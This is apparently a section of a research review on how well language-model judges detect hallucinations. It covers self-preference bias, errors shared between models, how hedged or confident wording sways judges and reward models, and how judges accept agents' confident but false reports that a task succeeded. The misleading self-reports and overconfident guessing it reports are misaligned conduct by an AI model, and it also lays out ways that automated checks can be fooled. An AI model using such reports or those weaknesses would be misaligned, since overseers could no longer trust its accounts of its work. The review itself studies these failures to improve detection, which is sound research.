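Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer from an equal pair in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither answer in an equal pair was its own.

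Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other end of the range, at −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had a bias close to zero.

The individual scores may be unreliable for two reasons. The models used to decide whether two answers were equally good differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. And if LongCat's answers appeal to every judge, LongCat will pick them too, and the method will count this as self-preference.

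*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and seven of the eight still did so when the researchers removed the instructions on how to rank. Revealing who wrote each answer made the effect about 8% smaller, so hiding authorship does not prevent the bias. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

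This is good evidence that a model's own answers do better with that model than with others, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers familiar wording or agrees with the medical content. The difference matters for hallucination detection because rewriting the text might remove a preference for wording but would not remove a false medical belief. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a uniform style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

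### Preferring an answer and accepting it

Preferring one answer to another is different from accepting a false one. Suppose a judge model puts the chance of an error at 70% for its own answer and 80% for another model's. It prefers its own, but a detector that flags anything above 50% would flag both. If it puts the chance at 10% for each, it has no preference and accepts both, even if one is false. Forced choices therefore provide little evidence about detection rates, and experiments in which the model judges one text at a time are more useful.

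Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" in a piece of writing, or passing a particular test in a piece of code. The judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement. For requirements that the text had failed, they calculated:

ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own text / average share wrongly passed in unrelated models' text

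The ratio compares two miss rates, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Because it measures missed errors, this test is closer to hallucination detection than any of the preference tests, although some of the errors, such as breaking a rule about commas, aren't false statements. On code, most of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. On written instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

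GPT-5's ratio is very large, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct. It probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and a small denominator makes the ratio large. Its own failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty. But a model that misreads a programming problem when writing code may misread it the same way when judging that code, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism.

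Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two texts than when they assessed one at a time. Results from paired comparisons therefore probably exaggerate the problem for a detector that sees a single text.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how often models accept wrong answers on nine tests, ranging from Sudoku to factual questions. Each model wrote out its reasoning before judging an answer correct or incorrect. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

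Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, because a better model avoids more of the errors that it could catch. Many reasoning models also check their work before they finish, which leaves few errors that a second check by the same model would catch. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

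The gain from checking is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers that a judge model accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when the judge was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. The gain also shrank as the judge's own answers became more similar to those of the model it checked, regardless of who made the two models.

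### Models that make the same mistakes

If a model misses an error because it learned the same false information that caused the error, it should also miss that error in any other model's text. Checking with a second model therefore helps less when the two models tend to make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. The link between accuracy and correlated errors, mentioned earlier, held after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer,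 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more attractive than others, and unrelated models would tend to choose them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that fail a legal question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option is attractive. For a detector, though, it makes little difference why two models make the same error.

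Kim, Garg and colleagues also showed how shared errors can look like favouritism. They marked other models' answers against those of one model, the "judge", so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. The judge never read the other models' text, so a familiar style could not have influenced it.

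Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Their measure, CAPA, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies that spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. If two models are each certain of their choices and right on 80% of four-option questions, by chance they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they agree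 on 75% of questions, κ is about 0.28, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions as correct or wrong, without seeing the right answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge resembles other good models and should score them well. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, and they were generally weaker for larger judges.

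Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%. The judge reversed their order and also accepted far too many answers from both. Similarity seems to add to a general tendency to accept answers, which was at least as large a problem here.

Goel and colleagues can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is. They also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher κ with models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

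A small calculation shows what this means for detection. Suppose that two detectors each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the second detector catches 24 of the 40 errors in every hundred that the first one misses. If their misses coincide completely, both miss 40% and the second detector adds nothing. In between, with a correlation r between their misses:

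share missed by both = 0.16 + 0.24 × r

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of pairs of judges. At that correlation, about 25% of errors would get past both detectors, and the second would catch 15 of the first one's 40 misses instead of 24. These estimates are rough because the judges' errors included false alarms as well as misses. All nine judges in the study were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

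*HACK* found little overlap between models' errors, which seems to conflict with these figures, but it compared models only on questions that both could answer. Errors on such questions depend on quirks of the prompt and the model, so another model often avoids them. Models are more likely to share errors caused by misconceptions and gaps in the training text, and a second opinion would be most valuable for those errors.

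### When a judge's beliefs override its task

A shared belief can also affect a verdict that isn't supposed to depend on belief. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate how persuasive an argument was on a scale from 1 to 7, and in some prompts told them to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence contains an argument, and people gave both a 1.

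In 88% of the failures analysed, the judge gave a high score even though its written reasoning mentioned that the argument lacked evidence. So the judge's explanation can include the right flaw without affecting the score.

To rule out the possibility that the models were just responding to the truth, as a detector should, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising Dr. Soriel Anvik, a fictional person about whom there is no truth to track. After the training, the model's rating of the bare claim "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6 out of 7. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These were the largest shifts, and the average shifts were between one and two points.

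The bleach verdicts would be fine as judgements of truth, but a detector could treat something false that it learned in training the same way. The effect also weakens reference-guided judging. In a further test, Zahraei and colleagues gave models a document that supported a claim contradicting what they had learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B overrode the document 89% of the time, GPT-4o mini 39% and OLMo-3 7B 19%. A detector that does this could miss an unfaithful answer because the answer matches its training, as in the earlier example of Google's founding year.

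## Experiments that change how confident the text sounds

Language models usually state their errors without hedging, so a detector that treats a confident tone as evidence would miss more of them. To test for this, researchers change a claim's tone but not its content. They can add doubt to a plain statement ("I'm not sure, but ...") or certainty ("I am confident that ..."). In the largest test, judges tended to accept claims less often after either change.

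### One answer in three tones

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMBER, a test built from 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then wrote hedged and emphatic versions of each answer, using the 20 expressions of doubt and 20 of certainty that language models produce most often. People corrected versions that sounded unnatural. Five LLM judges saw the question, the accepted answers and one version of the reply, and judged whether the reply was correct.

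The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted. There were 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right, hedged | Right, plain | Right, emphatic | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8% | 95.0% | 90.1% | 12.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.4% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 10.2% | 14.7% | 8.9% |
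| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 11.4% | 17.9% | 16.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted wrong answers more often when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 17.9% of the plain wrong answers and 11.4% of the hedged ones, a difference of about ten answers. But hedging also lowered its acceptance of right answers by 19.0 points, or about 160 answers. Hedging lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's acceptance of right answers by 5.2 points and raised GPT-4 Turbo's by 2.0, so the direction of the effect depends on the judge.

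By the formulas for d' and c, hedging moved GPT-4o's criterion (c) from +0.27 to −0.29, so it leaned towards flagging answers. Its d' also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.8. Lee and colleagues added hedges to both right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, and reacting to them made GPT-4o worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the hedges were also close to refusals. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might reasonably treat as a failure to answer. This could explain part of the penalty on right answers.

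Adding expressions of certainty to an answer did not generally make judges more likely to accept it. No judge accepted more of the right answers in their emphatic form. Four of the five accepted fewer of the wrong ones, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted 0.3 percentage points more. On Bing's answers, the largest rise in accepted errors was 1.3 points, or two answers out of 153. Judges almost always accepted plain assertions most often, perhaps because people normally answer factual questions that way. Remarks about one's own certainty can sound odd, as in a sample stating that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds.

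For comparison, nine people judged 100 of the answers, with three people assigned to each tone. They were 87.3% accurate on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up.

### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, set out to repeat this kind of test in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In their five-question pilot, GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95%) when they were assertive and 12 of 20 (60%) when they were hedged.

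The researchers checked the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates with simple hedges such as "I think" and "probably", and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. GPT-4o-mini then accepted 99.84% of the assertive correct answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones, so the penalty for hedging had disappeared.

This doesn't overturn the EMBER result. EMBER was in English, and people had revised its wording, so bad Hindi can't explain what it found. Datta and Baitalik also used milder hedges, shorter answers and a different judge. Their test was so easy that GPT-4o-mini got 5,110 of the 5,120 verdicts right, and the only wrong answers it accepted were seven that gave "Luna" for the Moon. With so few mistakes, the test can't show whether tone causes them. The pilot does show that the effect of a clumsily worded hedge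 can easily be mistaken for a bias against hedging.

Tone mattered much more when GPT-4o-mini compared two answers and could pick either or call a tie:

| Pair (1,280 of each) | Assertive answer chosen | Hedged answer chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, GPT-4o-mini almost always chose the assertive one, but it chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged right one only twice. Datta and Baitalik therefore describe assertiveness as a tie-breaker. They don't interpret this as a general bias against hedging, because a direct reply better suits a short factual question.

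EMBER reports a similar result for answers that were not clearly right or wrong. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers hedged GPT-4o's answers. This is a serious problem for anyone ranking models, because a model can rank lower for giving hedged answers.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested the effect of more assertive phrasing. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges, comparing two summaries of a document they could also read. The same model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, and the researchers made the tone of one more assertive. With a plain prompt, the assertive tone shifted 0.04 to 0.11 of the outcome probability towards that summary, depending on the judge. The shift grew to 0.08 to 0.14 when the prompt asked judges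 to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but was at most 0.02 when they had to write down evidence before scoring.

These shifts are small and may be partly noise. The measure counts movement towards the assertive summary and records any movement away from it as zero, so random variation can only raise it. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their test also included no false claims, so it doesn't measure missed errors.

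EMBER's judges tended to mark emphatic answers down, whereas the judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study slightly favoured assertive summaries. This may be because EMBER inserted explicit remarks about certainty, while Tapwal and colleagues changed the tone of the whole text, which is closer to how a fluent model writes.

### Judging without the right answer

Most of these judges had the right answer or the source. Tone could matter more to a judge that has neither. *JuryProbe* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts with and without a reference on claims in which a number had been altered. All three accepted the same false claim in 15.9% of cases without a reference and in none with one.

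Few experiments test the effect of tone without a reference answer, and none of them simply asks a detector for a verdict on a single text. The other half of EMBER comes fairly close. It has 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong response, and the judge must pick the right one without a reference answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Both plain | Wrong one emphatic | Right one hedged | Right one hedged, wrong one emphatic |
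|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 84.1% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 90.4% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 81.7% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 93.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

Every judge became slightly better at rejecting the wrong response when that response was emphatic. One such response gave the first prime number above 50 as "with a high degree of certainty, 51". Hedging the right response had a much larger effect and lowered accuracy, with Llama 3 8B choosing the wrong response more often than not. When the right response was hedged, a plain wrong response was also more successful than an emphatic one. In this test, wrong responses benefited from not sounding doubtful, but emphasis gave them no further advantage.

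In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same penalty for expressing doubt in five reward models. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train chat models. The researchers worded answers either as "The answer is ..." or as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". All five models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

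The earlier paper *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) showed that reward models also give a response a higher score when it states high confidence than when the same response states low confidence, whether people had originally chosen or rejected it. If these biases lead training to reward directness regardless of accuracy, chat models will learn to state their guesses without hedging, and there will be fewer hedges for a detector to react to.

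A lower score for a hedged error doesn't mean a detector would flag it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reject false or controversial claims in users' messages, with the claims worded in three tones. The unsure version began with words like "Could it be true that", the confident one with "Many people seem to agree that" and the very confident one with "I firmly believe that". Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse, by up to 15%, at rejecting the claims when the user sounded surer.

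This is the most direct evidence that models challenge a false claim less when it is stated confidently, but the wordings differed in more than tone. In "I firmly believe", the user states an opinion, and a model that tends to agree with users may go along with it. "Many people seem to agree" gives the model some reason to accept the claim. The unsure version is also a question, which invites the model to check. A detector reading a summary is under none of this social pressure, so the effect there could well be smaller.

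People also seem to be affected by wording when they have no reference to check against. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), participants made 2,400 judgements of claims, half of them false, and called 1,505 of the claims true. How often they accepted false claims varied with the framing. Participants who felt familiar with the topic accepted false claims at rates above chance in the original wording, but not reliably above chance in an authoritative wording. Here too, making a plain claim sound authoritative did not clearly make people more likely to accept it.

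### Explanations that support a wrong answer

Outside experiments, a confident answer often comes with reasons, and those reasons may persuade a judge more than the tone does. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using 14 models that can read images as judges. The judges saw an image, a question and an answer, but no reference answer. The researchers varied only the accompanying explanation.

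Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain justification and 29.9% with a deliberately persuasive argument. Both kinds of explanation also reduced rejections of right answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations therefore mostly shifted the judges' threshold towards acceptance (c rose by 0.39 in each case) and had no clear effect on how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones on average.

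The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with how much the technique reduced rejections. Empty text that only looked like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. Evidently, the judges were swayed by content that fitted the question and supported the answer. But Cai and colleagues didn't compare hedged explanations with plain ones, so hedging might still have made a difference.

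Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect. The judges answered 93.2% of a set of easy questions correctly by themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to those questions when the answers had no explanation, but only 77% when the answers came with a persuasive one.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed LLM judges the reasoning that a model had written before answering. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to factual questions, only 23.2% of which were right. It accepted about 50% of its wrong answers when given the answer alone, and about 86% when also given the reasoning (calculated from the published shares).

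The reasoning had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged the same answers. It accepted about 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, but its rejection rate for right answers also rose from 9% to 44%. Reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 made all the judges, including the strong ones, more likely to accept wrong answers.

Reasoning can also include doubts that the final answer leaves out. Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered "1958", although its reasoning included the possibility that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer. A judge that sees only "1958" has no sign of that doubt.

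### Agents that report their own success

A judge faces a similar problem when an AI agent operates a computer and then reports that it has finished the task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 such runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent had failed in 579 of the runs. The researchers then had 27 models judge whether each task was complete, using the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions, but no reference.

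Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and for the strongest judges by about two to one. A little of this imbalance arises because more runs failed than succeeded, so a judge with equal error rates on both would still make about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. The rest is acceptance bias, which also appears in many tests on unaltered text and varies greatly between judges. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 11.1% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 8.9% of the successful ones, while the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B wrongly accepted 53.7% and wrongly rejected 0.2%.

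Sun and colleagues think that judges rely too much on the agent's own account, so that a confident closing claim of success can fool them. To see what drives the verdicts, they removed parts of the input:

| Change | Verdicts that flipped | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different screenshots, or no marker showing where the agent clicked | 5–7% | under half a point |
| Agent's thoughts removed, actions kept | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
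| Thoughts and actions both removed | 22.7% | 7.2 points |

Running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots therefore flipped no more verdicts than chance would, while removing the text clearly flipped more. Judges were also worse at catching failures caused by misreading the screen than planning failures, which show up in the written record.

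This is good evidence that judges depend on the agent's text, but weaker evidence that they are misled by its tone. Removing the text made the verdicts less accurate overall, so it must contain more useful information than misleading claims. Much of its influence came from the list of actions, which hardly has a confident tone. The researchers also never changed the wording of a closing claim, so an agent that wrote "I think the file has been saved" might fool the judges just as often as one that wrote "The file has been saved."

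### Tone and the judge's own certainty

The EMBER figures allow a rough estimate of how much tone contributes to missed errors. If every plain wrong answer had come with a hedge, GPT-4o would have missed about 36% fewer of them, Llama 3 70B 26% fewer, GPT-3.5 Turbo 31% fewer and Llama 3 8B 76% fewer, while GPT-4 Turbo would have missed more. For most of these judges, then, most misses would have happened anyway. These judges had the right answer, and tone could account for a larger share of misses when judges don't have it. Emphatic wording explains almost none of the misses.

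Tone also can't explain why a detector fails to separate true sentences from false ones when both are equally plain. In the experiment by Kadotani and colleagues, the models had changed one phrase in a factual sentence, and the false sentences sounded no more confident than the true ones. The plain style may have made the detectors more likely to accept both kinds.

When a model checks its own text, the effect of tone is hard to separate from the effect of the model's beliefs, because a false belief can lead the model both to state an error without hedging and to fail to flag it later. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to add hedges to some of the errors the model firmly believes and some of those it doubts, and then ask it to judge every error without a reference.

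Fein and colleagues found a direction in reward models' internal activations that distinguished hedged wording from direct wording, and removed it. The models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so the preference for direct wording had not been helping them recognise good answers. After the change, the models still preferred direct wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but preferred hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly. The general preference for a confident tone had been masking a more useful signal, the models' own uncertainty about the answer.

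## From GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to current models

Much of the evidence on how models judge their own text comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models answer far more questions correctly, but they don't necessarily judge their own text better, because accuracy, calibration, detection rate and acceptance bias can each change without the others.

### False claims that GPT-4 could recognise afterwards

The largest reported gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model) and GPT-4 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three tasks:

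- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university (none had)
- whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights (it never did)

Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before working out the answer. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't trace a route or test whether a large number is prime in a single step. The models therefore often guessed wrong and then wrote an explanation to match. Asked whether 9,791 is prime, GPT-4 replied that it isn't, because it equals 13 × 751, but that product is 9,763. The researchers call this snowballing, because one error leads to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

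They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, about the false claim from each explanation. For example, they asked GPT-4 whether 9,791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 correctly answered "no" both times.

| Task | ChatGPT's wrong answers (of 500) | False claims ChatGPT recognised | GPT-4's wrong answers (of 500) | False claims GPT-4 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
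| Prime numbers | 339 | 36.9% | 374 | 92.5% |
| Senators | 153 | 68.6% | 435 | 74.3% |
| Flights | 410 | 96.6% | 442 | 94.3% |

On average, ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87.0%. Almost all of that gain came from the questions about prime numbers. On the flight questions, both models were already close to the maximum. On the senator questions, the gain was about six points, or ten if the paper's count for ChatGPT (98 of 153, or 64.1%) is right and its reported percentage is wrong.

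GPT-4 answered fewer of the original questions correctly than ChatGPT did, but it was better at detecting its own errors. Errors made by guessing before any reasoning are often easy to catch, and GPT-4 made more of them. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced wrong answers from 902 to 141 of 1,500 for ChatGPT and from 1,251 to 58 for GPT-4. GPT-4 still recognised the false claims in 55 of its 58 remaining errors, so in this case the errors that remained after reasoning were no harder to catch.

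Zhang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. This omission matters most in the prime number task, where every number was prime and "no" was therefore the right answer to every question about a factor. A model that always denied divisibility would have recognised 100% of its false claims without doing any arithmetic. GPT-4's rise from 37% to 92.5% may therefore reflect better arithmetic, a greater readiness to say "no", or both. Asking about numbers that do have the proposed factor would help distinguish these explanations.

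### Why another test found no gain

Kadotani and colleagues compared nearly the same two generations and found almost no difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of its false factual sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo caught 23%.

Most of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of claim tested. A model can calculate whether 13 divides 9,791 and look up a flight in the list it was given, but it has to recall where a musician was born. GPT-4 also gained little on the senator questions, which are the closest match to the sentences Kadotani and colleagues used. In one failure, it wrote that Willis Smith, a senator for North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked about this in a new conversation, it repeated the claim and added that Smith had graduated in 1917. Smith never went there, but GPT-4 didn't correct the error because the new conversation gave it nothing to check the claim against.

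The prompts, rather than the type of claim, probably explain why the detection rates were so much higher overall in the snowballing study, even for senators. Zhang and colleagues asked about one specific claim, such as whether John P. Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, and GPT-4 replied that it was Bowdoin College. In the other study, the model was asked only whether a sentence contained misinformation, so it had to find the doubtful part itself. In the snowballing study, the researchers or ChatGPT had already picked that part out. A detector checking a whole page also has to find the doubtful claims itself, so 87% is too optimistic for ordinary use.

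In the test by Kadotani and colleagues, chain of thought raised detection to 58% for both models, possibly by dividing each sentence into parts. The questions in the snowballing study were already divided. But chain of thought can't explain GPT-4's large gain on prime numbers, because that prompt required a plain yes or no.

### Accuracy rose faster than confidence fell

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that in internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding unsupported additions when told to use only a supplied text. OpenAI measured unsupported additions partly with human raters and partly by having GPT-4 classify the text. If GPT-4 judged its own writing too leniently, the automatic part of that comparison would have overstated its score.

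OpenAI reported that the tuned version of GPT-4 was less well calibrated than the pretrained version. Both versions belong to the same generation, so the model's age can't explain the difference.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares models from GPT-3.5 to o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers generated yes-or-no reasoning questions automatically, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They then asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 overestimated its accuracy by about 60 percentage points and o1 by about 20, with GPT-4o and two Llama models in between.

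Stated confidence was very similar in all five models, so o1 was less overconfident mainly because it got more answers right. If the questions had become harder as the models improved, the gap between confidence and accuracy might not have narrowed.

GPT-3.5's 60-point gap between confidence and accuracy may be unusually large for its generation. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the model was right at most 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Either the questions were systematically misleading or the model favoured one answer that was usually wrong.

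People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Their average confidence was 70%, only four points too high, so accuracy at this level doesn't have to come with as much overconfidence as these models showed.

The models' confidence still predicted their accuracy. When GPT-4o and o1 were ten points less confident, they were about 25 points less accurate, compared with about five points for people. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time when it reports 100% confidence, which is within the range Sun and colleagues found for the best models. At 90% confidence, it would be right only about 59% of the time, little better than guessing.

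The researchers interpret this steep slope as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, the psychological term for the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The slope reflects poor calibration, because the models become more overconfident as their confidence falls, but it may also make errors easier to find. A developer who knows that a model reporting 90% confidence is nearly guessing can flag every answer below, say, 95%. That would still miss errors made at full confidence, where the best three models were wrong 14% to 20% of the time.

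High stated confidence also persists in models newer than o1. When Liu and colleagues tested gpt-6-sol as a hallucination detector, it reported at least 90% confidence in most of its wrong verdicts.

### How newer models score their own work

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores five models gave their own work with the scores human experts gave it. The researchers, who work for the payments company Visa, had each model describe five levels of risk for businesses that accept cards, from grocery stores to online gambling, and name three typical kinds of business for each level. Every model then scored all five sets of descriptions out of ten for accuracy, reasoning, consistency, completeness and usefulness. The researchers repeated the scoring ten times and averaged the results. Twenty-six payments experts scored the same texts without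 knowing which model had written them.

The last column below is calculated from the published scores and from each model's gap to the average of the other four judges.

| Model | Its score for its own text | Experts' score | Difference | Other models' score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 8.81 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 8.88 | +0.20 | +0.51 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 7.73 | +0.79 | +0.58 |
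| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.05 | +1.03 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.20 | +1.14 | +0.37 |

The last column is positive in every row, so the models also overrated each other's texts. Gemini and Grok rated their own texts far above even that inflated level, while GPT-5.1 and Claude rated theirs below it. GPT-5.1 was probably a stricter judge in general, not just of its own text, because it scored Claude's text only 0.14 points higher than the experts did.

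Hiding the models' names shrank the gap between each model and the other judges by about a quarter on average, but never reversed it. This agrees with the medical study described earlier, in which judges still favoured their own answers when they couldn't see who wrote them.

These models belong to roughly the same generation, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as how each developer trained its model. But the evidence for each model is thin, because each wrote only one set of descriptions. Repeating the scoring ten times measures how consistent the judge is but adds no new text. The experts varied enough that Claude's difference of 0.20 could easily be chance, though the differences of a point or more for Grok and Gemini could not.

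The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues compared the models' risk levels with four years of payment data. Gemini's risk levels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual risk, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5.1, although the experts had preferred GPT-5.1's text. Each model named only 15 kinds of business, so the difference may not be real, but Gemini's high ratings of its own work may have been less mistaken than the experts' scores suggest.

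Giving text a high quality score is also different from missing a false statement in it. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, the same Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of 14 judges and caught the most invalid feedback. A developer who chose a detector from the payments scores alone would have rejected that model.

### How often current models guess

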